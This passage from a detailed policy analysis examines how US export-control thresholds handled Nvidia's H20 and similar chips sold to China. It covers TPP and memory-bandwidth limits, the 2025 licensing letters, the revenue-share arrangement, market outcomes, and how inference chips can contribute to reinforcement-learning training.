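To stay out of 3A090.b.2 as well, the H20 needs more than 740 square millimetres of logic. The die area is the least certain part of the calculation because the usual figure comes from chip analysts, not Nvidia. They generally treat the H20 as an H100 die with many of its processing units switched off, which would give it an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 2.9. BIS's later conduct also suggests that the H20 was outside paragraph b. If it had been covered, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before selling it to China, and BIS could have demanded a licence under the published rule instead of writing letters.

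Intel planned chips for China with the same computing speed as Nvidia's H20. TechNode (2024) reported that two versions of Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator for China would perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 92% fewer than the original's 1,835 trillion. Intel left the memory unchanged at 128 gigabytes and 3.7 terabytes per second. The matching speeds are unlikely to be a coincidence, and neither company had any reason under the rule to slow the memory.

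Calling this a loophole is only partly fair. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one aim of the controls as limiting the damage to US industry by letting it keep selling China less advanced technology. The H20 was less advanced by the rule's own measure, so any mistake was in that measure.

The H20 was also subject to some controls. IFP places it in 3A991.p, the entry with much lighter controls, because its arithmetic and link speeds both exceed that entry's thresholds. Chips in 3A991 need a licence if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. The government later used this end-use rule as its grounds for acting.

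### Loose memory and attached memory

BIS restricted fast memory in December 2024, but not in a way that affected the H20. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack, or of the package if the stack is in one.

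The threshold is low for modern HBM. The H20's 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth come from six stacks, or about 670 gigabytes per second each. At roughly 110 square millimetres per stack, the density is about 6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, three times the threshold.

Paragraph c excludes packages, such as the H20, that contain both HBM and logic and whose dominant function is processing. A Chinese company therefore needed a US licence to import six loose HBM stacks, but not to import the same six on an H20. The exclusion does not cover HBM attached to a logic chip that serves only as its control interface, so a seller can't avoid the licence requirement by adding a simple controller.

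In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced military AI and impair its domestic semiconductor industry. The distinction between loose and attached HBM makes sense for the second purpose. Loose HBM helps Huawei build its own accelerators, but the stacks on an H20 don't because, as IFP notes, a buyer can't remove them and put them on a Chinese chip. However, BIS also described HBM as critical to running AI at scale, and for that purpose an attached stack is at least as useful as a loose one because it comes with a working processor.

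### The April 2025 letters

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it what exporters call an "is-informed" letter. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the government told it on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, to other D:5 countries, or to companies headquartered there or with an ultimate parent there. The requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". On 14 April, according to the part of the filing that TipRanks reproduces, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

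Policy was unsettled even that week. IFP cites an NPR report, also dated 9 April, that after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago the administration had backed away from restricting the H20.

AMD had a similar chip for China, the MI308. The Commerce Department said the MI308 and its equivalents also needed licences, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. AMD warned investors of charges of up to $800 million.

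Neither company's filing gave numerical limits. Intel told its Chinese customers what the three limits were, the Financial Times reported this, and TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) relayed the report. Meeting any one of the three limits was enough to require a licence.

| Measure | Reported limit (GB/s) | H20 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
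| Input-output bandwidth | 1,100 | about 1,030 |
| Both combined | 1,700 | about 5,030 |

The H20's input-output bandwidth totals about 1,028 gigabytes per second, with 900 for its links to other GPUs, according to IFP, and about 128 for its connection to the host computer. investingLive repeated the report's statement that the H20 and Gaudi chips far exceed the limits. That is true of the H20's memory, but its links alone would apparently have been within the limit. The 2022 test set a lower limit for links, at 600 gigabytes per second.

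Nvidia and Intel describe different bandwidth thresholds in their accounts of the BIS letters. Nvidia's account refers to the H20's own bandwidth, 4,000 gigabytes per second, while Intel's threshold starts at 1,400. The Chinese version of Gaudi 3, at 3,700, would be below the first and far above the second. Either BIS sent the companies different terms or Nvidia left the numbers out of its summary.

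A letter also binds only the company that receives it. A start-up whose chip had memory as fast as the H20's could have read all of 3A090 and found no reason to apply for a licence. BIS had conceded that measuring compute was not enough, but it had not told most of the industry what it was now measuring.

### From refusal to revenue share

Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025, before the letter took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

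In July, the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025). In August, the government began issuing licences, and President Trump confirmed that it expected 15% of the revenue from the H20 and the MI308. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put this into effect. At the price IFP assumes, $12,000 per chip, the government's share would be $1,800. The payment does not limit what the chip can do in a supercomputer, which was the risk the government had cited in April.

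China's government then discouraged the purchases Washington had just allowed. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and in August officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, and large orders never arrived because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Those sales were less than 0.1% of the $57 billion in revenue Nvidia (2025) reported for the quarter.

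Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the RTX6000D. Reuters reported in August 2025 that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the 1,400 limit in the April letters. In September, Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying that chip too.

The United States next offered China a much stronger chip, the H200, which a January 2026 rule made eligible for case-by-case review. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies and collected a 25% tariff by routing the chips through US territory. China let in few of the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were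 in Hong Kong.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped selling them there. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced the halt, which appears to cover the H20 as well as the H200 because both are Hopper chips. AsiaOne reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

On the figures above, the H20 is still outside 3A090. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies covers items in 3A090, except HBM, and 4A090, along with related entries for products that contain such chips. A data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 H20s would have an aggregate TPP of almost 24 million, twice the rule's threshold, but none of it would seem to count. The April 2025 letter would not clearly apply either if the operator had no Chinese parent and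 the chips never went to China.

### How much capacity was at stake?

IFP, which wanted the sales stopped, put the pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent at $16 billion, or about 1.33 million H20s at $12,000 each. China already had roughly a million of them.

Nvidia's accounts support the order of magnitude of the 1.3 million figure. Its H20 sales in the April quarter, the sales it could not complete and those it expected to lose in the next quarter total $15.1 billion. But chips worth about $4.6 billion of that had already shipped. If the accounts and the 1.3 million figure cover largely the same orders, the letter stopped about 875,000 chips rather than the full 1.3 million.

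The size of the order for 1.33 million H20s depends on the measure. IFP counted chips and called the order more than six times as large as Colossus, xAI's cluster of about 200,000 GPUs in Memphis. In arithmetic performance, the whole order equals about 199,000 H100s, roughly the same as Colossus. In memory bandwidth, it equals nearly 1.6 million H100s.

The table converts the order into H100 equivalents by both measures and compares it with the stock of H200s in Hong Kong and with the roughly one million Ascend 910C accelerators that IFP thought Huawei could build from stockpiled parts. Huawei rates each 910C at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 3.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

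| Stock | Chips | H100s of arithmetic (TPP) | H100s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 orders, early 2025 | 1,330,000 | 199,000 | 1,590,000 |
| Possible Ascend 910Cs | 1,000,000 | 760,000 | 955,000 |
| H200s in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 860,000 |

Of the three orders, the H20 order is the smallest by the rule's measure and the largest by memory bandwidth. This is the best argument against a threshold based only on arithmetic, because a very large amount of text-generating capacity looked small by that measure.

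Bandwidth alone does not explain the H20's strategic importance. Intel's Chinese Gaudi 3 had the same TPP, more memory than the original H20 and 93% of its bandwidth, so a bandwidth threshold would have treated the two chips almost identically. Yet the $16 billion went to Nvidia, while Intel missed even its worldwide target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024. Chinese engineers already knew Nvidia's software, and Nvidia could deliver in volume.

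The H20's bandwidth also did not make it better than Chinese chips at every kind of inference. IFP called it far more powerful at inference than anything non-US companies were selling in China, and put the Ascend 910C at about 60% of the H100. But in the CloudMatrix384 report, Huawei's engineers measured 1,943 output tokens per second for each 910C running DeepSeek-R1, compared with Ant Group's 714 for each H20. The comparison favours Huawei, which was testing its own system with a model that suits the H20 poorly. The H20 could easily be faster with a different model or with few users. IFP's stronger argument was that Huawei could not make enough chips.

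### The supercomputer claim

IFP also argued that the buyers would probably break the existing supercomputer rule, and that Tencent probably already had, judging by its reported use of H20s for training. US regulations define a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic, or 100 of 64-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.)

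IFP used 74 trillion operations per second as the H20's 32-bit speed, which puts the limit at about 2,700 chips. That speed is for TF32, a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them less precisely. At ordinary 32-bit precision, the H20 performs 44 trillion operations per second, which raises the limit to about 4,500 chips. The choice barely affects the argument, since the order would still fill almost 300 clusters at the higher limit, compared with nearly 500 at the lower one.

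It is less certain that H20 clusters would fall within the volume limit. IFP estimated that 2,700 H20s in a standard layout would occupy about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the 41,600. However, the definition counts only the computing power within any 41,600 cubic feet, so an operator who spread the racks about 2.7 times as thinly would stay below 200 petaflops and could build as large a site as it liked. If the ordinary 32-bit speed is used, spreading them 1.6 times as thinly would be enough. This would take more floor space and longer cables, so IFP was right that a company building in the usual way would exceed the limit. But it was wrong to suggest that the only way to comply was to build hundreds of separate data centres.

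The government adopted part of this reasoning. According to Nvidia's filing, the licence requirement was meant to address the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". IFP added a note to its article saying the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. That overstates the filing, which describes a risk and does not allege a breach by any buyer. IFP's case remains a plausible inference from the size of the orders.

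Like 3A090, the supercomputer rule measures arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth. About 400 H100s reach its limit of 200 petaflops in TF32. An operator can assemble nearly seven times as many H20s before reaching that limit, with eight times the total memory bandwidth of the H100s.

### American technology and Huawei

Supporters of the sales made two arguments. The first was that Chinese developers should keep depending on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell them enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was still making a version of the argument in April 2026, when he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

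Developers write AI programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, and moving them to another maker's chips takes work. Li (2026), in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, reported that China was preparing to admit a limited number of H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek while continuing its campaign for self-reliance. By then, legal H20 sales had been negligible for about a year, yet Chinese developers evidently still depended on CUDA. This supports Huang's view of CUDA's strength but weakens the case that Nvidia had to keep selling to preserve it. Chinese companies already owned a million or more H20s, and their engineers went on using CUDA to run them.

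The second argument was that Huawei would take whatever business Nvidia lost. US regulations contain a test for this kind of claim, called foreign availability, which is met if a buyer can get a comparable product from a non-US source in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. In early 2025 Huawei probably couldn't supply enough. According to IFP, it had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC through shell companies, and about a year's supply of HBM before the December 2024 control. Even if Huawei had turned all of this into a million 910Cs, together they would have had only 60% of the total memory bandwidth of the H20 order. But they would have had almost four times its arithmetic performance, so an official who relied on TPP could have reached the opposite conclusion.

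Later events fit the argument better on the surface, but they happened while Washington was permitting sales. James describes domestic chips as having cornered the Chinese market by August 2026, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*, reported that companies were shifting their spending to domestic chips. The US refused H20 licences for about three months, while Beijing has resisted Nvidia's chips, including the far better H200, for more than a year. If US policy had been the main obstacle, buyers should have returned once it eased.

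Nvidia's supporters can reply that Beijing learned from the April letters not to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off overnight. That may be true, but China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips is much older than the H20, and Lutnick's remark about addiction probably also made Beijing less willing to buy the chip. The sequence of events doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

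### What a longer ban might have done

The letters reduced legal shipments. Nvidia's own estimates imply more than $10 billion in lost H20 sales over two quarters. IFP could also cite DeepSeek's chief executive, whom it quotes as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. He was talking about the earlier controls on stronger chips, but a developer short of computing power would presumably have felt the loss of the H20s too.

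IFP expected a further benefit, because each H20 took up manufacturing capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American buyer. That benefit applies to chips Nvidia has not yet made, but not to the stock it already had, on which it took the $4.5 billion charge. Nvidia had originally forecast a $5.5 billion charge and said the final figure was lower because it could reuse some materials, so it recovered part of the stock's value but not most of it.

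Chinese companies also had other sources of chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1.1 million chips, most of them presumably more powerful than the H20. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, bases the total partly on private sources and sells its full data to subscribers. The public evidence is weaker. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, but China counts by where a machine was made and Taiwan by where it goes first, and the category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues give more weight to prices. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain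 unless they contained AI chips.

ByteDance and other Chinese companies have found that they can train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips, three people told Liu for *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*. A ban on the H20 alone would have pushed some buyers towards such workarounds, but it could still have slowed them down, because the workarounds cost more and work less well than a data-centre chip bought legally.

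How much losing access to the H20 would have slowed Chinese companies is unknown. April to July 2025 was the only period when Washington blocked sales of the chip while Beijing still let companies buy it. Those companies began the period with about a million H20s installed and several billion dollars' worth newly delivered, and three months was too short for a shortage to show up in the models they released.

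## Can inference chips help to train models?

Most inference chips can help to train models, because part of training consists of running the model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many practice answers, which is inference, and its developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Researchers in China have used H20s to generate the answers and H800s to update the weights, which cost less than using H800s for both. A buyer can train on H20s alone, but needs about 6.7 to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100. A chip with built-in weights cannot train a new model, but developers can train other models on the text it produces.

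### What training needs beyond inference

Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training takes about six, because it runs the same forward pass as inference and then a backward pass that takes about four. An inference chip's arithmetic circuits can usually do both passes, given suitable software.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. In training, the chip has to save intermediate values from every layer during the forward pass for use in the backward pass, whereas in inference it can discard most of them immediately. Training also requires more memory for each weight. A common method stores a 16-bit weight, a 16-bit gradient (the calculated direction and size of the change), a 32-bit master copy of the weight and two 32-bit running averages based on earlier gradients. The master copy needs 32 bits because a single update can be too small to change a 16-bit number. Together,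 these values take up 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight model, compared with 70 gigabytes for inference at 8 bits.

Training also needs fast links between chips. When many chips train copies of a model on different data, they have to combine their gradients at every step, while copies that only answer users' questions can work independently. The 2025 survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* describes large training systems built from Google's TPUs as using high-bandwidth memory and links designed for this kind of exchange.

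Inference chips vary widely in what they lack.

| Chip | Main shortage for training | Training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | arithmetic speed | possible but slow |
| Google TPU 8i | size of the linked group | possible, but not the main purpose |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | matrix arithmetic above 8 bits | not intended, perhaps possible |
| Groq LPU | memory capacity | impractical |
| Etched's 2024 design | support for anything but inference | impossible as announced |
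| Taalas HC1 | any way to change the main weights | impossible |

Google designed the TPU 8i alongside a training chip, the TPU 8t. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that the 8i has 80% of the 8t's peak arithmetic, a third more memory and 32% more memory bandwidth. The largest difference is in how many chips a network can connect, which is up to 1,152 for the 8i and 9,600 for the 8t. Google says both chips support "the full AI lifecycle".

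The low precision of Maia 200's matrix circuits makes training awkward. They handle only 4-, 6- and 8-bit numbers and leave 16- and 32-bit work to a separate vector unit, according to *Maia 200*, a technical reference page. This doesn't rule training out, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model with most of the matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers.

Storing the 1,120 gigabytes above would take almost 4,900 of Groq's first LPUs, and intermediate values would take more. Taalas's HC1 could at most train an adapter, and it would have to pass the error backwards through the fixed layers. That means multiplying by each weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and Taalas has published nothing to suggest that its circuits can do this.

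### Training on H20s alone

The H20 can perform at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100 and H800 can perform about 989 trillion, or 6.7 times as many. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of an H800 machine at 2.85 times that of an H20 machine. At those prices, the same peak rate costs more than twice as much with H20s as with H800s.

Using more chips also means more communication, so the real ratio is higher. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, found that updating a model's weights cost about 3.1 times as much per token on H20s as on H800s. At the hourly prices they used, $1.85 and $5.28, one H800 did the work of about nine H20s. (Their costs, at least 0.2 cents per generated token, must be in some other unit, but that does not affect the ratio.)

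Yan and colleagues may have used a slower, plug-in version of the H800. They list the chip at 756 trillion operations per second with 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which matches that version, while Zhong and colleagues list 989.5 trillion and 3.35 terabytes per second. If Yan and colleagues used the slower version, five H20s would equal one H800 on paper, and the losses in practice would be larger.

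The best-known claim of large-scale training on H20s concerns Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, reported that Tencent names the H20 as the training chip in its documentation. The published training script uses 16-bit arithmetic, splits the weights and gradients across many GPUs, and turns on fast direct links between servers. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, these settings would suit several recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs, so the only evidence for the H20 is Tencent's own statement. They also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, which is far too high for the arithmetic that matters most in training.

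IFP noted that the instructions accompanying Tencent's statement cover only fine-tuning, a later stage that usually takes much less computing than the original training. Tencent could have done the rest of the training on other chips, and it had reported using A100s and H100s for other models.

If Tencent did train the whole model on H20s, the chip's slow arithmetic would have made the job expensive but still feasible. IFP put the training at 3.5 × 10^24 operations and calculated that 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months. It rightly thought the true minimum was closer to nine, because the four-month figure assumes that the chips use 90% of their peak arithmetic capacity for useful work. At a more realistic 40%, finishing in two months would have taken about 1,700 H100s or 11,200 H20s, which was roughly 1% of the million or so H20s in China by early 2025.

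### Why reinforcement learning uses so much inference

In one step of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. A checker scores them, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or by running a piece of code. The update makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the formula that one widely used method, GRPO, applies to the attempts at each problem:

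Advantage = (attempt's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them used compute. After each update, the model generates new attempts with its new weights.

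Published measurements suggest that generation usually takes at least half of training time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) measured at least 50% on a 1.5-billion-weight model, and *SRT* (2026) measured an average of 65% across four training algorithms. Longer answers tend to raise the share. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, *TAILROLL* (2026) found that generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a training step, or 62%, and *SortedRL* (2026) put it at up to 70% of computing resources. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and more than 90%. In their own tests, the share was 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with long reasoning.

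Most of these papers propose ways to speed up generation, so their authors had reason to choose workloads in which it was slow. Some of the measured time is also idle time, when most chips have finished and are waiting for the longest answers. Running more generation in parallel can also reduce generation's share of each step. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a test in which 64 H200s each ran a copy of a 14-billion-weight model. This spread out the generation work, so the weight update, which took 104 to 115 seconds, made up a larger part of each step.

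If the developer trains once on every token the model writes, generation accounts for only about a quarter of the arithmetic, even in a step where it takes 62% of the time. Generating each token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Generation takes longer because decode depends on memory bandwidth, which TPP does not count.

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of existing text. Pretraining involves generating text only when developers add synthetic text, so inference chips can save less there.

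### Systems that combine H20s and H800s

StreamRL, which Zhong and colleagues at Peking University and StepFun published in April 2025, puts generation and updating on separate chips. In the mixed test, 32 H20s in a cloud data centre generated attempts for Qwen2.5-7B, and H800s in another data centre updated the weights. A dedicated 80-gigabit link carried the attempts one way and the new weights the other. Compared with the same system running entirely on H800s, the mixture processed 23% to 31% more attempts per unit of hardware cost. (The paper's better-known figure, a speed-up of up to 2.66 times, comes from tests that used only H800s.)

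The link was not much of a bottleneck. Zhong and colleagues report that sending the weights of a 72-billion-weight model took less than 10 seconds, under 2% of each step. That seems low for 16-bit weights, which would need at least 14 seconds at the link's full speed, but even 14 seconds would be under 3% of the step.

Yan and colleagues tested AReaL-Hex on mathematical reasoning with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. They compared clusters of roughly equal hourly cost, such as 32 H800s, 88 H20s, or 24 of each. The mixed clusters trained 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone. Because the connection between the two kinds of chip was slower, at 1.5 gigabytes per second, transferring weights took 13.5% of the total time in the mixed clusters, compared with 1.9% when all the chips were H800s.

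Another comparison in the paper is more informative about export rules because it held training speed roughly constant. The paper says only that the mixed cluster had 32 GPUs, but the cluster's hourly cost implies eight H800s and 24 H20s.

| | H800s only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| H800s | 24 | 8 |
| H20s | 0 | 24 |
| Hourly cost | $126.72 | $86.64 |
| Combined TPP, at the usual H800 peak | 380,000 | 183,000 |
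| Tokens per second, 1.5-billion-weight model | 18,400 | 17,900 |
| Tokens per second, 7-billion-weight model | 5,980 | 6,000 |
| Tokens per second, 14-billion-weight model | 2,160 | 2,300 |

The 24 H20s replaced 16 H800s, although their combined peak arithmetic performance equals that of fewer than four H800s. Entry 3A090 covers the H800 but not the H20, so a buyer with this workload could have done the same training with a third as many restricted chips. The result may not hold for much larger models, and Yan and colleagues measured speed over 30 steps rather than the quality of the finished model.

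The H20's low price explains most of the financial saving. On the paper's figures, an H20 generated about 95% as many tokens as an H800 for 35% of the price. If the two chips cost the same, the mixture would lose its advantage. But a Chinese developer who cannot buy enough H800s may care more about how many H800s the H20s can replace than about the price.

Even weaker chips can help to train models. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes CadenceRL, which spreads generation across Huawei Ascend chips, H800s and the BI-V150 from Iluvatar CoreX, another Chinese chipmaker. Only the H800s updated the model. The BI-V150 performs 96 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,536, unless its TPP is higher at another precision. That is just below the 1,600 minimum for paragraphs a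 and b.

In tests with Qwen3-8B, the generation pool that produced the most tokens per dollar had 16 Ascends, 16 BI-V150s and no H800s. Li and colleagues also report up to 48% more output than with other scheduling software, but this comparison does not measure the benefit of adding the weaker chips.

### Programmable inference ASICs

A programmable inference ASIC could take the H20's place in such a system if the operator can load new weights often enough. In *TAILROLL*'s two long-answer tests, an ordinary training step took 16 and 52 minutes, so new weights would arrive between one and four times an hour. Sending an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits over StreamRL's link would take less than two seconds. Chips that can already switch between models should be able to keep up if their software can replace the weights without lengthy preparation.

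Numerical differences between the chips are a harder problem. The update uses the probability that the generating chip gave each token, and Gholipour and colleagues warn that two systems can calculate different probabilities from identical weights. This distorts the update. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes two remedies in a system where 16 GPUs generated attempts and eight updated a mixture-of-experts model. Its developers recorded which experts processed each token and reused those choices during the update. They also corrected for the remaining probability differences, within set limits. An ASIC that generated text with 4-bit numbers while GPUs updated at 16 bits would probably need more correction.

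Generating a single response quickly matters less here than in a chatbot, because most attempts can run in large batches. Groq's LPU has too little memory to run large batches efficiently, but it might suit the few very long attempts that delay a training step. CadenceRL already tends to move long attempts to the chips that handle them best, usually H800s.

### Data from a fixed model

A chip with built-in weights can't load new ones, so after a few training updates its attempts would come from an outdated version of the model. The chip could stay current if the developer trains only an adapter, using GPUs, and Taalas's software allows users to replace the adapter after every step. It could also run the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model that some training methods use to keep the model being trained from changing too much.

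Generating synthetic data is a more obvious use of inference chips, because the model that writes the data doesn't have to change. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a training set of about 2.27 million examples. Two finished models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of the reasoning in it. For some coding problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers per problem, and the developers kept those that passed automatic tests. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

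The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 57.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, after this stage. The developers then trained it to prefer answers from Qwen3 32B to those from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, which raised the score to 62.7%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.6%. Fixed models had therefore written the data for both stages before the model began learning from its own attempts, although pretraining also contributed to the score. Reinforcement learning improved instruction-following more, raising the score on one test, IFBench, from 28.3% to 41.6%.

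Fixed teachers have limits. When the developers trained their model further to imitate Qwen3 32B directly, it got worse. Llama 3.1 8B, the model on the HC1, would be a weaker teacher for reasoning, though the use of Qwen3 0.6B suggests that even a poor model can supply useful examples of what to avoid.

Producing a data set of this size takes few chips. If the 2.27 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens, eight H20s could generate them in about six weeks at the 6,400 tokens per second that Lian and colleagues measured for a Qwen model of similar size to QwQ-32B. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning may also be worth keeping. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a second record of what the model learned, alongside its weights. If so, a developer could pass on some of the benefit of that training as text.

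### What an "inference-only" promise can cover

Makers of inference chips advertise the chips' use in training. In *Maia 200*, its announcement of a chip "built for inference", Microsoft says its Superintelligence team will use the chip for synthetic data and reinforcement learning to improve future models. Gupta and Mugazambi describe the TPU 8i as optimised for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and Google Cloud presents it as a system for inference and reinforcement learning.

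A seller can sometimes promise that a chip will not update a model's weights. The HC1's circuits prevent updates to its main weights, and Groq's LPU has too little memory for updating to be economic, but the H20 can update weights. No seller can promise from the design alone that a chip will not contribute to training, because generating an answer for a customer and generating one for a training run are the same operation and differ only in what the operator does with the text afterwards.

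An exemption for inference-only chips would therefore reduce, but not eliminate, a developer's need for restricted chips in reinforcement learning. In the AReaL-Hex comparison, the number of restricted chips fell from 24 to eight. A developer who could not get those eight would need about 70 more H20s to replace them, based on the nine-to-one ratio implied by Yan and colleagues' costs.

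## Would a different measure draw a better line?

A test that measured memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic would cover the H20, which a TPP threshold misses. It would still miss some chips that keep their data in SRAM, and chipmakers would design to the new limit as they did to the old ones. BIS already has a bandwidth limit for exports to China, but it uses that limit only to decide how strictly to review applications for chips that the arithmetic test covers.

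### Adding bandwidth to the arithmetic test

TPP and density have a practical advantage over the alternatives because an exporter can calculate both from a few specifications, and a designer knows them before the first chip is made. But they give makers an incentive to build chips like the H20, with slow arithmetic and fast memory. The simplest reform would keep both measures and add a limit on DRAM bandwidth, so that exceeding any one limit would bring a chip into entry 3A090. The 2022 test, by contrast, covered only chips that exceeded both of its limits.

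Congress has considered a definition that includes bandwidth. The GAIN AI Act was a 2025 bill to make chip companies serve American customers before selling to China and certain other countries. In the Senate Banking Committee's text, a chip is an "advanced integrated circuit" if it meets the arithmetic thresholds in paragraphs a and b of 3A090, or if it has DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a sum of at least 1,700. Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers the same bandwidth figures after the April 2025 letters, and the H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the DRAM threshold. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as an attempt to deal with President Trump's decision to allow H20 sales. A version from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also covers products "functionally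 equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090. That wording could cover a chip that meets none of the numerical thresholds, but its maker would have to guess whether the chip was covered.

Even this bill used processing performance to decide how strictly to treat a chip. The text printed in September (US Congress, 2025) set out a policy of denying licences for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It would have held back less advanced chips only while American buyers were waiting for them. With a TPP of 2,368, the H20 would probably have counted as less advanced.

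The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Cointelegraph, *US Senate passes GAIN Act, prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales*), but Congress left it out of the final act that December. The chip industry's trade association, SIA, had fought the measure, calling its requirements "impossible to comply with as a practical matter" and objecting that BIS would have to presume denial whenever a company could not give the required certification (SIA, 2025). A less noticed problem was that the Senate committee's text let BIS add technical parameters only from three years after enactment, whereas BIS had needed to replace its own first test after one year.

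A memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second would also cover some chips that are not mainly for AI. AMD says Venice, its general-purpose server processor, has a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second, so the rule would need to exclude ordinary server chips.

The combined limit addresses a narrower workaround. Under separate limits, a chip could have 1,399 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,099 of link bandwidth. The 1,700 limit on the sum leaves the same chip only 300 for its links. A maker therefore gains little by moving data traffic from one channel to the other. But the sum treats the two kinds of bandwidth as interchangeable when they aren't. Faster links don't help a model that fits on one chip, but they matter a great deal when thousands of chips train together.

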